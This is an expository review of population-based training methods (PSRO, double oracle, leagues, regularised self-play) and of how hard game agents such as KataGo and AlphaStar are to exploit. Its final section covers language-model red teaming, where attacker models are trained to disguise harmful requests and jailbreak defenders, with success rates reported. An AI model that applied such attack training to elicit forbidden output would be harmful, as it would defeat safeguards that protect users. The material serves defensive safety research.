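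Double oracle reaches that answer slowly. If the opponent plays 5, 6 wins 2 points and every higher number wins only 1, so the best response is 6. The highest number in the population can therefore rise by at most one a round. Zhang and Sandholm then have the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. With $k$ digits there are $2^k$ numbers, but the game needs a number of states proportional only to $k$. With 20 digits, and so 1,048,576 numbers, double oracle with random starting policies needs at least 350,000 rounds on average.

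Their results for zero-sum games differ in what they assume:

| What the players can see | Starting policies | How the algorithm breaks ties | What takes exponentially many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full state | Any | Any way | An exact or almost exact equilibrium |
| Part of the state | Random | Any way | An approximation within a fixed margin |
| The full state | Random | The slowest choice among equally good best responses | An approximation within a fixed margin |
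| The full state, with only one route to each state | The slowest possible | The slowest choice of both equilibria and best responses | An approximation within a margin proportional to $1/k$ |

The exponential number of rounds in the first row applies only when an almost exact equilibrium is needed. In that row's game, one player tries to guess the other's string of digits, and double oracle gets within $1/t$ of equilibrium after $2t$ rounds.

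Zhang and Sandholm constructed these games as worst cases, and they don't show how common such games are. They report that in practice double oracle tends to reach strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games with too many states to list. Their constructions also rely on players choosing at the same time, whereas Go players alternate. The results therefore don't settle whether PSRO would need an enormous number of rounds in Go.

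The proofs also assume exact best responses, which make the number game take more rounds. A learner that answered 5 with 900,000 instead of the exact best response would still win, and would skip almost 900,000 rounds. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) proves that in symmetric zero-sum games, as long as the population lacks some strategy that an equilibrium uses, at least one such missing strategy does not lose to the current mixture. A learner that only had to avoid losing could therefore add one of these strategies every round, though it isn't guaranteed to. The exact best response is often not part of any equilibrium, so longer training in each round doesn't always mean fewer rounds.

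If each round of PSRO took 568 GPU-days, the average for the Go adversaries, 100 rounds would take 56,800 GPU-days, or about 2.6 times as much compute as the original KataGo network. If each round took 31 GPU-days, the average for the victims, 100 rounds would take about 3,100, or 14% as much as the original network. The total within that range would depend on how often a round had to discover a new attack and how often it only had to correct a known weakness. The total could also exceed the range, since the Go adversaries were small networks that never had to play well in general.

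### Training several responses at once

Ordinary PSRO trains one generation of responses at a time, because each needs the finished policies from earlier rounds. Pipeline PSRO arranges several policies in a hierarchy and trains them in parallel, each against an equilibrium mixture of all the policies below it. When the lowest policy still training stops improving, the algorithm freezes it and adds a new policy at the top. The next policy up then becomes the lowest one in training, with much of its training already done.

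The lowest policy trains only against frozen opponents, so the method keeps PSRO's guarantee. The policies above it train against a mixture that is still changing, which wastes some of their training. McAleer, Fox and colleagues therefore expect speed to rise less than proportionally with the number of workers. They report that adding workers sped up convergence in several games. Their program also beat all existing bots at Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game-tree complexity of about $10^{50}$.

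Training best responses in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce computation. If each response takes a week, 50 in a row take almost a year. Five workers could at best reduce that to ten weeks, but they would use at least as many GPU-days. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) criticize parallel methods for leaving the number of best responses unchanged in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*.

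Some ways of running PSRO in parallel also lose its guarantee. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Rectified PSRO, which trains each policy only against opponents that it beats or ties. McAleer, Fox and colleagues tested it on rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that beats each of the other three by 2/5 of a point. Starting from rock, the method adds paper and then scissors. It then looks for the best response to an equal mix of rock and scissors, the two strategies that rock beats or ties. That response is rock, which wins 1/2 a point on average against the mix, while the fourth strategy wins 2/5. The same happens for paper and scissors, so the method stops without adding the fourth strategy, which beats its final mixture by 2/5 of a point every game.

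### Doing without the payoff table

Efficient PSRO, by Zhou and colleagues, doesn't need separate games between old policies to fill the payoff table. Like anytime PSRO, it adjusts the weights on the opponent's old policies while a new response trains against them, using the results of the training games.

Zhou and colleagues report that, on two small poker games, this reached similar exploitability with less than a tenth as many games as other PSRO methods that don't train in parallel. A saving of that size is consistent with their budget, where 10 million of the 11 million games were payoff games, so removing them leaves one eleventh. In the Go estimate above, the payoff table took about 5% of the games, so the same change would save about 5%. They also report running more than 50 times faster, but that figure includes the benefit of training several responses in parallel.

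The algorithm no longer has a direct record of which policies beat which. The mixture weights depend on the response it is training, so a poor response can produce poor weights. They also keep changing during the round, so the response no longer has a fixed target. Zhou and colleagues describe the method as limited to two players.

Learning each response still takes computation. To reduce it, the researchers continue training the previous response instead of starting again, and they choose initial weights that carry over what the last round learned. Without this, they say, the computation needed for retraining would grow with the population.

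### Sharing one network

PSRO policies that start from scratch may each have to relearn skills that are useful against any opponent. *NeuPL* (2022), short for neural population learning, avoids this by using one network for the whole population. The network receives the opponent mixture $\sigma$ as an extra input, so it represents a different policy for each mixture:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\sigma)$$

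Here $o$ is what the player has observed so far and $\theta$ is the network's single set of parameters. Most of the network processes observations the same way for every policy, and only the last part, which chooses the action, takes $\sigma$ as input. This design assumes that general skills carry over between opponents but strategic choices do not. Keeping the strategic part separate also limits the risk that learning to beat one opponent will make the player worse against another.

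How much this saves depends on how much the policies have in common, as Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek note. The Go experiment gives some idea of how much compute reusing skills can save, although it used separate networks. Training the first ring adversary from a random start took 2,223 GPU-days. Training the atari adversary from an early version of that ring adversary took 1,237, and training the stall adversary from the finished version took 211. The comparison is rough because the ring adversary trained to beat the undefended KataGo network, while the other two trained to beat $v_9$.

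When policies share parameters, training one can change all the others, whereas ordinary PSRO keeps exact copies of its old opponents. The policies may also share mistakes. If the shared part of the network failed to recognise rings of stones, changing $\sigma$ would probably not correct the failure, and the population would be less varied than its size suggested.

A successor called Simplex-NeuPL trains the network on randomly chosen mixtures as well as those that PSRO would select. Zhang and colleagues explain that the aim is a policy that can respond well to any mixture, including mixtures of opponents of unequal strength.

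### Mixing policies at each decision

PSRO may also need many rounds because it draws one policy and uses it for the whole game. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two games of rock-paper-scissors. One player picks the game, and then both players make their moves. The other player's policy must specify a move for each game, so there are $3\times3=9$ possible policies. In 122 of 150 trials, PSRO had to add all nine. With ten games, there would be $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible policies.

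XDO, or extensive-form double oracle, lets the player combine policies within a game. At each decision, the player may choose any move that at least one policy in the population would make there. Three policies are then enough for the example, because one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors together supply all three moves in both games.

A best response can beat the current mixture only if, at some decision, it uses a move that the population doesn't yet include there. Every round except the last therefore adds at least one such move, and the number of rounds is at most the number of distinct situations a player can face. In Leduc poker, XDO needed about a tenth as many rounds as PSRO.

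Each round of XDO takes more work than a round of PSRO, however, because PSRO solves a small table of results between whole policies, while XDO solves a sequential game that grows towards the full one. McAleer, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that solving the original game directly would be faster when an equilibrium needs most of the available moves. XDO does best when an equilibrium needs only a few moves at each decision.

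*Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) gives a less favourable bound that counts the work inside the rounds. XDO halves its permitted error each time it meets the current limit, and the number of solver iterations needed rises with the inverse square of that error. Ignoring changes in the size of the game, the $j$-th halving therefore multiplies the work by

$$\left(\frac{1}{2^{-j}}\right)^2=4^j$$

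which is already more than 1 million after ten halvings. In the worst case, the number of halvings can be as large as the number of situations, making the total cost exponential. On a sequential version of Colonel Blotto, XDO was still much more exploitable than a rival method after visiting more than 1 million situations. The rival, PDO, computes best responses at regular intervals instead of waiting for an error limit. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) repeats the exponential bound and attributes part of XDO's cost to solving each enlarged game from scratch.

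Both bounds hold because one counts rounds and the other counts total work. For a game as large as Go, XDO would need a neural network to solve the restricted game. McAleer, Wang and colleagues tested a version that uses one, and it outperformed PSRO on a modified version of Leduc poker and on a game with continuous actions. They warn, however, that the convergence guarantee may not apply to this version.

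### Learning both responses from the same games

When the two players have separate populations, PSRO normally trains each player's response in separate games. Joint Experience Best Response, which Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek introduced in February 2026, records one set of games between the current mixtures and trains both responses from it. In their Leduc poker experiment, standard PSRO used 10,000 games for each player in each of 100 rounds, or 2 million in all. The joint method used 1 million. Because the design itself halves the number of games, the experiment tested how much accuracy the joint method would lose.

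The joint method stayed close to PSRO in Kuhn poker, which is small enough for the recorded games to cover every situation. In Leduc poker, the method's simplest version stalled while PSRO kept improving. The recorded games came from the mixtures, but a best response often has to make moves that the mixtures rarely or never make, so the learner has no reliable evidence of what those moves lead to. Self-play has the same coverage problem, but here it arises within a single round of PSRO.

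One remedy made the new policy copy the old mixture where data was scarce. This helped, but it prevented the policy from improving in those situations. Making about 10% of moves random also helped a little, but making more than 40% random gave worse results than no exploration. The most effective remedy was to let each player follow its unfinished best response half the time while recording the games. With this change, the method came close to PSRO's accuracy using half as many training games.

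To remove the remaining gap, they went back to separate training every tenth round. This took 1.1 million games, 55% of PSRO's total, and matched PSRO's accuracy. The method with targeted exploration also did about as well as PSRO in three simulated games with continuous movement, where they could only estimate exploitability. All these results are averages over three runs.

Their theoretical guarantee is of little use at the best setting. If a share $\delta$ of the play is exploration, payoffs span a range $R$ and each response is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, the final mixture is within

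$$\varepsilon+2R\delta$$

of equilibrium. At $\delta=0.5$ this comes to $\varepsilon+R$. Since no policy can ever lose more than $R$ relative to a best response, the bound excludes nothing. The evidence for the method at that setting is therefore entirely experimental.

The method also doesn't reduce the number of games needed to fill the payoff table. At 1,000 games per entry, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the table would take about 10 million games, so halving the other 2 million would reduce the total by only about 8%. The saving is larger with more players, because one set of games can then replace several. In Go the saving would mostly disappear, because a single population can play both colours and PSRO trains only one response a round.

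## Whether populations of opponents make game agents harder to exploit

Training against a population usually takes more compute than self-play, so it is worthwhile only if it produces better agents. Most researchers who compare the two measure playing strength, through ratings or matches. But an agent can become harder to exploit while getting weaker at ordinary play, as the final victim in the nine-round Go experiment did.

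### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar is probably the best-known agent to come out of a population. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained it to play StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players build armies and see only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, they explain that the game is full of non-transitive strategies, so self-play can cycle. They therefore trained a league of twelve agents, which added frozen copies of themselves to the pool of opponents as they improved:

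| Type of agent | Number | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | All past players and the current main agents |
| Main exploiter | 3 | The current main agents |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players |

The main agents are the ones meant for use, one for each of the game's three races. They meet past players more often if those players beat them more often. If past player $j$ wins a share $w_j$ of its games against the agent, the agent draws it with probability

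$$p_j=\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Three opponents that win 60%, 20% and 0% of their games against the agent would supply 75%, 25% and none of its practice against past players. PSRO's equilibrium weights instead depend on how the frozen policies perform against one another, regardless of which ones most often beat the policy in training.

A main exploiter has the same role as the adversary in iterated adversarial training, except that its victims keep learning while it attacks them. Vinyals and colleagues periodically reset the exploiters to a policy learned from human games, to encourage variety. In the nine-round Go experiment, each adversary instead continued from the one before, and they all ended up capturing rings of stones.

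Each of the league's 12 agents trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, a total of 16,896 chip-days. Three quarters of that compute was used to train exploiters.

The game's public ladder measured the strength of the finished main agents, which rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaStar played under an anonymous account, and that the games do not directly measure how well it would perform against opponents who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

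They came closer to measuring exploitability in a smaller experiment, which used one map and one race. They trained leagues with and without exploiters:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three types | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance, introduced by Balduzzi and colleagues, compares two populations when each plays its best mixture against the other. Vinyals and colleagues use it to measure exploitability, and the exploiters improved their results a great deal. But the measure detects only weaknesses that some player in the opposing population can already exploit. It also scores the whole league, so the exploiters may have raised the score partly by being useful members of the mixture.

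A second comparison varied only the main agents' choice of opponents:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current agents only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current agents, half past players weighted by difficulty | 1,540 | 71% |
| Past players weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | About 70% |
| All past players equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | About 70% |

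Self-play was almost as strong as the best method, trailing it by 21 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 47% against it. But self-play was much worse at retaining the ability to beat its old opponents, which the ratings alone did not show. Playing only past opponents fixed the forgetting but left the agent hundreds of Elo points weaker in the training time available.

An agent can't learn a strategy from past opponents if none of them uses it. When Vinyals and colleagues trained an AlphaStar agent without any human data, it reached an Elo of 149, below the 418 of StarCraft's "Very Easy" built-in bot. They explain that an agent that fights well on the ground does worse at first if it builds aircraft, and is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to make aircraft worthwhile. AlphaStar's variety of strategies therefore came from human games as well as from its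 league.

During the full training run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents did better against a separate set of agents trained to follow particular human strategies. Vinyals and colleagues take both as signs of growing robustness. However, the exploiters may have become less successful because they did not train long enough to find the remaining weaknesses, as seems to have happened with some of the adversaries in the nine-round Go experiment. The agents that followed human strategies had not trained to beat AlphaStar. Neither test involved training a new adversary for a long time against a frozen, finished main agent.

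### New adversaries against population-trained agents

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran that kind of test in two much simpler games. They suspected that earlier defences had failed because the victim met too few different adversaries. Their method trains one agent, the protagonist, against $n$ opponents that differ only in their random starting parameters. It alternates between training the opponents against a frozen protagonist and training the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. It has no payoff table and does not keep old policies, so it is closer to iterated adversarial training with many adversaries at once than to PSRO.

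Unlike the nine-round Go experiment, this one varied the number of opponents while keeping the protagonist's training fixed at 25 million steps. Czempin and Gleave then froze the protagonist and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps. For most settings, they trained five protagonists and attacked each with three adversaries.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a victim trained by self-play. Against a victim that had trained with 80 opponents, it needed almost twice as many. With 20, 40 or 60 opponents, the number of steps generally fell in between, although the results were noisy and each increase in population size helped less than the last.

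Longer attacks gave a different ranking. By the end of the 50 million steps, adversaries beat the population-trained victims on average, while their average results against the self-play victims got worse. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an adversary against a self-play victim is less stable. Some of the self-play victims were also hard to attack from the start. Training against a population delayed the first successful attack and made the victims more alike, but it did not prevent longer attacks from succeeding.

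The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the target. The defender knows which one, and the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's behaviour. At first no adversary could outperform the self-play agents. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel that let the players send each other tokens. An ideal player would ignore the messages, because the opponent has no reason to send anything helpful. With 50 tokens, an adversary playing the defender scored almost twice as much against the self-play aggressor as the aggressor's ordinary opponent had.

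Training the aggressor against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and using 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear further improvement. An adversary now needed at least as much training as the victim to outperform it, and even with twice as much its advantage was small. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many states it has. If so, a large game might not need a huge population. Two simple games are not enough to establish this, and the ring attack in Go has so many variants that it is hard to say what would count as one strategy there.

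The defence is expensive. All $n$ opponents train for as long as the protagonist, so the total is $n+1$ times the cost of self-play. With 80 opponents it comes to

$$81\times 25\text{ million}=2{,}025\text{ million steps}$$

Attacking the population-trained agent took nearly 30 million steps, about 1.5% of that agent's own training, while attacking the self-play agent took up to 60% of its training. The attacker therefore needed more steps against the population-trained agent, but far fewer relative to the defender's training. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation for the defender is often tolerable because defenders tend to have more computing power and may be able to limit how often an attacker can play. They also point out that more self-play usually doesn't help once an agent has converged, although they did not test self-play with 81 times the training.

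### Self-play with a restraint

Games with hidden information often require mixed strategies, as rock-paper-scissors does. Ordinary self-play can fail badly in them, which is partly why researchers developed PSRO and similar methods. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) proposed that simpler methods work at least as well if tuned properly.

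The simpler methods are policy gradients, which directly raise the probability of actions that turned out well. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next policy in self-play by

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and KL measures how different two policies are. The first term favours actions with high estimated value. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference $\rho$, often one that gives every action equal probability, and the third keeps each update small. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method, has similar parts, including a bonus for randomness in the policy.

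The disc game of Balduzzi and colleagues shows why the pull can stop cycling. There, each step of plain self-play multiplies $r^2$, the squared distance from the equilibrium at the centre, by $1+\eta^2$. Suppose each step also moves the agent back towards the centre by a fraction $\eta\alpha$ of its distance. The new squared distance is

$$r^2\left[(1-\eta\alpha)^2+\eta^2\right]$$

With $\eta=\alpha=0.1$, the factor in brackets is 0.9901 instead of 1.01, so the agent spirals inward. This example is favourable because the pull is towards the equilibrium itself. In most games, the policy would settle on a compromise between the equilibrium and the reference. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves convergence to such a compromise for one policy-gradient method in self-play. "Best-iterate" means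 that the best policy found so far approaches the compromise, though the latest one may not.

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven methods on five games: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. Most earlier papers on PSRO and its variants had measured exact exploitability only in games like Leduc poker, which has 936 such situations. The five games are still small enough to compute an exact best response in under two minutes, so the results do not depend on how well anyone trained an exploiter.

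The researchers tried 50 settings with three random seeds for each method and game, then reran the best five with ten new seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. The three ordinary policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. The other four, including PSRO and a neural version of fictitious play, did not outperform them in any game. Matches between the trained policies ranked the methods in much the same order as exploitability did.

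PSRO did poorly in most of the games. In one version of Hex, it sometimes found an exact equilibrium, but with the same settings it failed on other seeds. On their scale, 0 is an equilibrium and 1 means that a best responder wins every game. In all four of the hidden-move board games, at least half of the PSRO settings ended above 0.98. They also tested whether PSRO needed longer training for each response. The table gives the exploitability that the best tenth of settings reached:

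| Game | 125 to 8,000 games per response | 2,500 to 160,000 games per response |
|---|---|---|
| Hex with hidden moves | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Hex, where a blocked move loses the turn | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Tic-tac-toe with hidden moves | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tic-tac-toe, where a blocked move loses the turn | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Training each response for longer made PSRO worse, probably because it left time for fewer rounds. At ten moves a game, training one response for 160,000 games would take 1.6 million steps, so 10 million steps would be enough for only about six responses, or three for each player.

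Another test suggests that poor learning is only part of the problem. Rudolph and colleagues ran fictitious play with exact best responses instead of neural networks. After 512 rounds on three of the board games, it was still about 190 to 800 times as exploitable as a method that adjusts the choice in every situation on each pass.

The paper doesn't claim to have settled the matter. It tested only the original PSRO, not its dozens of variants, and four of the five games are alike. All the methods seemed to keep improving after 10 million steps, so PSRO might have caught up with more training. PSRO also used a different learning algorithm to find its responses, deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a population from the effect of the learning algorithm. A version of PSRO that trained its responses with PPO would have helped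 to separate them.

The results may explain why self-play looked worse in earlier comparisons. The policy-gradient methods did best with an unpredictability bonus of 0.05 to 0.2, while the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with the usual settings could easily have concluded that self-play doesn't work in these games.

### Stratego and Generals.io

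Self-play with this kind of pull, called regularised self-play, has also produced strong players in much larger games. Stratego has around $10^{535}$ possible states, and players hide the identity of their pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, which learned the game using a reference policy that changes from time to time. DeepNash ranked third among human players on the Gravon website, and Zhang and colleagues report that it won nearly every match against existing Stratego programs. Vincent de Boer, a co-author and former world champion, said he would expect it to do very well at the World Championship.

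In 2025 Sokota and colleagues went further. According to Straka and colleagues, they reached superhuman play in Stratego with a single regularised policy-gradient learner.

Straka and colleagues asked whether choosing opponents from a population is necessary if the basic learning method is good enough. They trained an agent for the strategy game Generals.io only against its current self, with a bonus for unpredictability, for seven days on four graphics processors. It won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games, and 70% of those against the stronger players. An earlier agent by two of the same researchers used a population, human games and hand-designed rewards, and reached only the top 25. The new agent also had a different network and a much faster simulator, so the improvement doesn't show that dropping the population helped.

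All these results measure playing strength rather than exploitability. They show that an agent can reach the top of a large game with hidden information without training in a league. The Generals.io agent's longest match against a top human lasted 256 games, which gave that player time to look for a weakness, but training an adversary against a frozen copy of the agent is a much more thorough test.

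### Old checkpoints in Big 2

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compares training opponents in a four-player card game where the first to get rid of all their cards wins. One agent trained against its current policy, another also met up to 20 saved versions of itself, or checkpoints, and a third trained only against a rule-based player called Smart. Patwa then tested each agent in 1,000 games against three copies of each of three simple programs. Random picks any legal play, Greedy makes the weakest legal play, and Smart tries to preserve good combinations for later. An average player would win 25% of the time.

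| Training opponents | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Current policy and old checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Patwa's explanation is that old checkpoints make mistakes that the agent can already exploit, so games against them waste part of a small training budget. The whole run took 7 to 13 hours on a laptop. He adds that the extra variety might improve robustness over a longer run.

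The gaps between the first two rows are small, at 1.0 to 1.5 times the standard error of the difference with 1,000 games per figure, and Patwa trained only one agent of each kind. A second learning method showed larger gaps in the same direction, which makes the result more believable. But the agents learned from different amounts of data, even though they played the same number of games. In self-play against the current policy, the agent learned from all four seats, whereas games with checkpoints gave it no training examples from the seats the checkpoints occupied. This difference in data alone could explain the gaps.

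Patwa did not train an opponent to exploit the agents, so the experiment does not show which agent would be easier to exploit. The opponents Random, Greedy and Smart never adapt to the agent they face.

### Taking away the victim's moves

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an adversary that deletes some of the victim's legal moves before the victim chooses, which the ordinary rules of a game would not allow. In Kuhn poker, which has three cards, the adversary learned to stop a player facing a bet from folding the lowest card and from calling with the highest.

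In the largest game, a version of Leduc poker with 40 cards, a victim that normally lost 0.09 a hand lost 0.63 when moves were deleted at random and 3.00 when the adversary chose which to delete. In ordinary Leduc poker, a trained victim lost about 0.6 a hand when a learned set of deletions was suddenly applied. When both sides kept training with the deletions in place, the victim's losses rose to 2.65, and a victim trained from scratch with the deletions did no better. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from an opponent learning to exploit a player who can no longer respond properly.

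Kujur's result has little bearing on exploitability as the KataGo researchers use the term. Their adversary makes only legal moves, and a perfect player would withstand it. But even a perfect player can lose if someone else removes the right move from its options. Kujur states that averaging over past strategies and keeping a diverse population can't restore the missing options. He tested averaging with neural fictitious play, which also collapsed, but he did not test PSRO.

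### Why the results differ

The studies that compare ways of choosing opponents used very different tests:

| Study | Was training equal? | What tested the finished agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyals and colleagues | Exploiters were extra agents to train | Other agents in the experiment |
| Czempin and Gleave | No, populations cost $n+1$ times as much | Newly trained adversaries |
| Rudolph and colleagues | Yes, 10 million steps each | An exact best response |
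| Patwa | Same number of games, but less data with checkpoints | Three rule-based programs |

Populations look best where they received extra training, and self-play looks best where the training budget was fixed. Populations may add some robustness but need much more compute to do so, or the extra training may account for most of their advantage. To find out which, researchers would need to give self-play the same total compute and then attack both agents equally hard.

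In the small board games that Rudolph and colleagues studied, the difficulty is learning to randomise between moves without cycling through strategies, and a learner can encounter a good share of the important situations in 10 million steps. Regularised self-play suits these games well. Go, by contrast, doesn't require mixed strategies, and KataGo's weakness lay in positions that its own games rarely produced. A bonus for unpredictable moves would probably have added few of those positions to its training. The success of regularised self-play in hidden-move tic-tac-toe is therefore weak evidence that it would have protected KataGo.

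The strength of the exploiter matters most in large games, where nobody can compute a best response. In Patwa's results, an agent trained only against Smart won 37.8% of its games against Smart, while an agent that had never trained against Smart won 43.5%. If Smart had been the agent being tested, the dedicated attacker would have made it look harder to beat than it was. Any claim that a population has made an agent harder to exploit has to rule out the possibility that the exploiter was weak.

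None of these studies ran PSRO on Go at KataGo's scale. Tseng and colleagues proposed it but did not try it, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. PSRO's best result in a large game is probably McAleer, Fox and colleagues' success at Barrage Stratego, which also tested playing strength rather than how hard the agent was to exploit.

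## Attacker and defender training for language models

Before releasing a language model, developers usually put it through red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful or forbidden responses out of it. Human testers are expensive, and a model can learn to resist a fixed set of test prompts without becoming much safer. Researchers have therefore begun training a second model to write the attacks. This attacker and its target, the defender, can train against each other through self-play, iterated adversarial training or policy-space response oracles, as game-playing programs do.

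### The game and its rewards

The state is the conversation so far. Given an objective $o$, such as obtaining advice that the defender should withhold, the attacker writes message $p_k$ in turn $k$ and the defender writes reply $y_k$:

$$p_k\sim\pi_A(\cdot\mid o,p_1,y_1,\ldots,p_{k-1},y_{k-1}),\qquad y_k\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid p_1,y_1,\ldots,p_k)$$

No rule decides who has won. A judge, usually another language model, reads the exchange and assigns the rewards.

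If the judge scored only harmfulness, a defender could win every time by refusing to answer anything. Researchers therefore include harmless requests and reward the defender for answering them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one amount for harmfulness, $r_h$, and another for correct use of refusals, $r_f$:

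| Prompt | Response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $r_h+r_f$ |
| Harmful | Safe response that isn't a refusal | $r_h-r_f$ |
| Harmful | Harmful response | $-r_h-r_f$ |
| Harmless | Safe answer | $r_h+r_f$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $r_h-r_f$ |

The attacker receives the negative of these amounts, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the intent of the request it was told to rewrite, and both sides earn one for using the right format. These extra rewards mean the full game is not zero-sum, so the guarantees that equilibria provide in zero-sum games like Go don't automatically apply.

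Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler, zero-sum version, in which the judge gives −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one, including a refusal. At a Nash equilibrium, the judge would rate the defender's response to every prompt as safe. If some prompt drew an unsafe response, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would score −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the two policies would not be in equilibrium.

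The theorem doesn't guarantee that the defender is helpful. If no safe response to some prompt scores above 0, an attacker that always sends that prompt and a defender that always refuses are in equilibrium. To connect the theorem with their actual rewards, Liu and colleagues treat the extra reward terms as limits on which policies are allowed. One limit is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They write that the theorem still applies unchanged, but its proof relies on the defender being able to refuse everything, which this limit rules out. A repaired proof would have to assume that some allowed policy can refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones without ever giving an unsafe response. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

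### Updating both sides together

In the experiments, a single network plays both attacker and defender. It starts from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. As attacker, it rewrites half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones to make them harder to handle, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. In each role, the network first writes out reasoning that the other role can't see. A judge called WildGuard labels the result, and reinforcement learning updates the network from both roles' rewards. Training stops after 200 steps.

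The main version also trains on 30,000 examples of ordinary conversation, to keep the model pleasant to talk to. Liu and colleagues compared it with a defender that had the same extra examples but trained against a fixed set of prompts. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the five models they trained, the results were:

| Measure | Original model | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
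| Success of ready-made attacks (HarmBench) | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Preferred to GPT-4o in conversation | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |
| Prompts with precise instructions followed | 80.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% |

Self-play produced the safest model, but that model refused a few more harmless requests. It also got worse at following precise instructions, though the loss was almost the same when training used fixed prompts, so self-play probably didn't cause it. Scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the losses were larger relative to the safety gain. The success rate of disguised harmful requests fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, but the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.4% to 93.6%, and its conversation score dropped from 24.7% to 21.4%.

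Without the conversation examples, self-play reduced the success rate of disguised requests on Qwen2.5-14B to 27.2%, but the conversation score fell to 21.0%.

The method needs little compute. Each experiment took about two to four hours on four H200 graphics processors. Without the conversation examples, self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed prompts, about as expected given its 50% more training samples. Training one side doesn't have to pause while the other trains a long best response.

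Using one network for both roles has a drawback similar to the shared judgement of two KataGo copies. Llama's earlier safety training affected its behaviour as an attacker, and it refused to write about 25% of the attacks requested of it, compared with about 0.1% for the Qwen models. Among later projects, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps a single model for both roles, while *ACEA* (2026) describes a system called MAGIC that separates them so that the two objectives don't interfere. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which introduced a method called AdvGame, also trains two models.

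### Alternating rounds

MART is an early example of alternating between attack and defense. As *ReSI* (2026) describes it, one model generates prompts that draw unsafe responses, developers fine-tune the target on safe responses to those prompts, and the cycle repeats.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train both the attacker and the defender with reinforcement learning. Because the defender can otherwise dominate from the start, they first train the attacker alone, on single messages and then on whole conversations. They then alternate between the two models, training one for a fixed number of steps while the other is frozen. Both are Qwen2.5 models. The attacker has 7 or 14 billion parameters, and the defender has 7 billion.

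GPT-4.1 judges each response and gives it an attack score $\mathcal{A}$ between 0 and 1. The attacker tries to raise this score and also receives a reward for coherent prompts that follow its assigned strategy. The defender receives $1-\mathcal{A}$ on harmful objectives and a helpfulness score $\mathcal{H}$ on harmless ones. The attacker's reward doesn't depend on $\mathcal{H}$, which is another reason the game isn't zero-sum.

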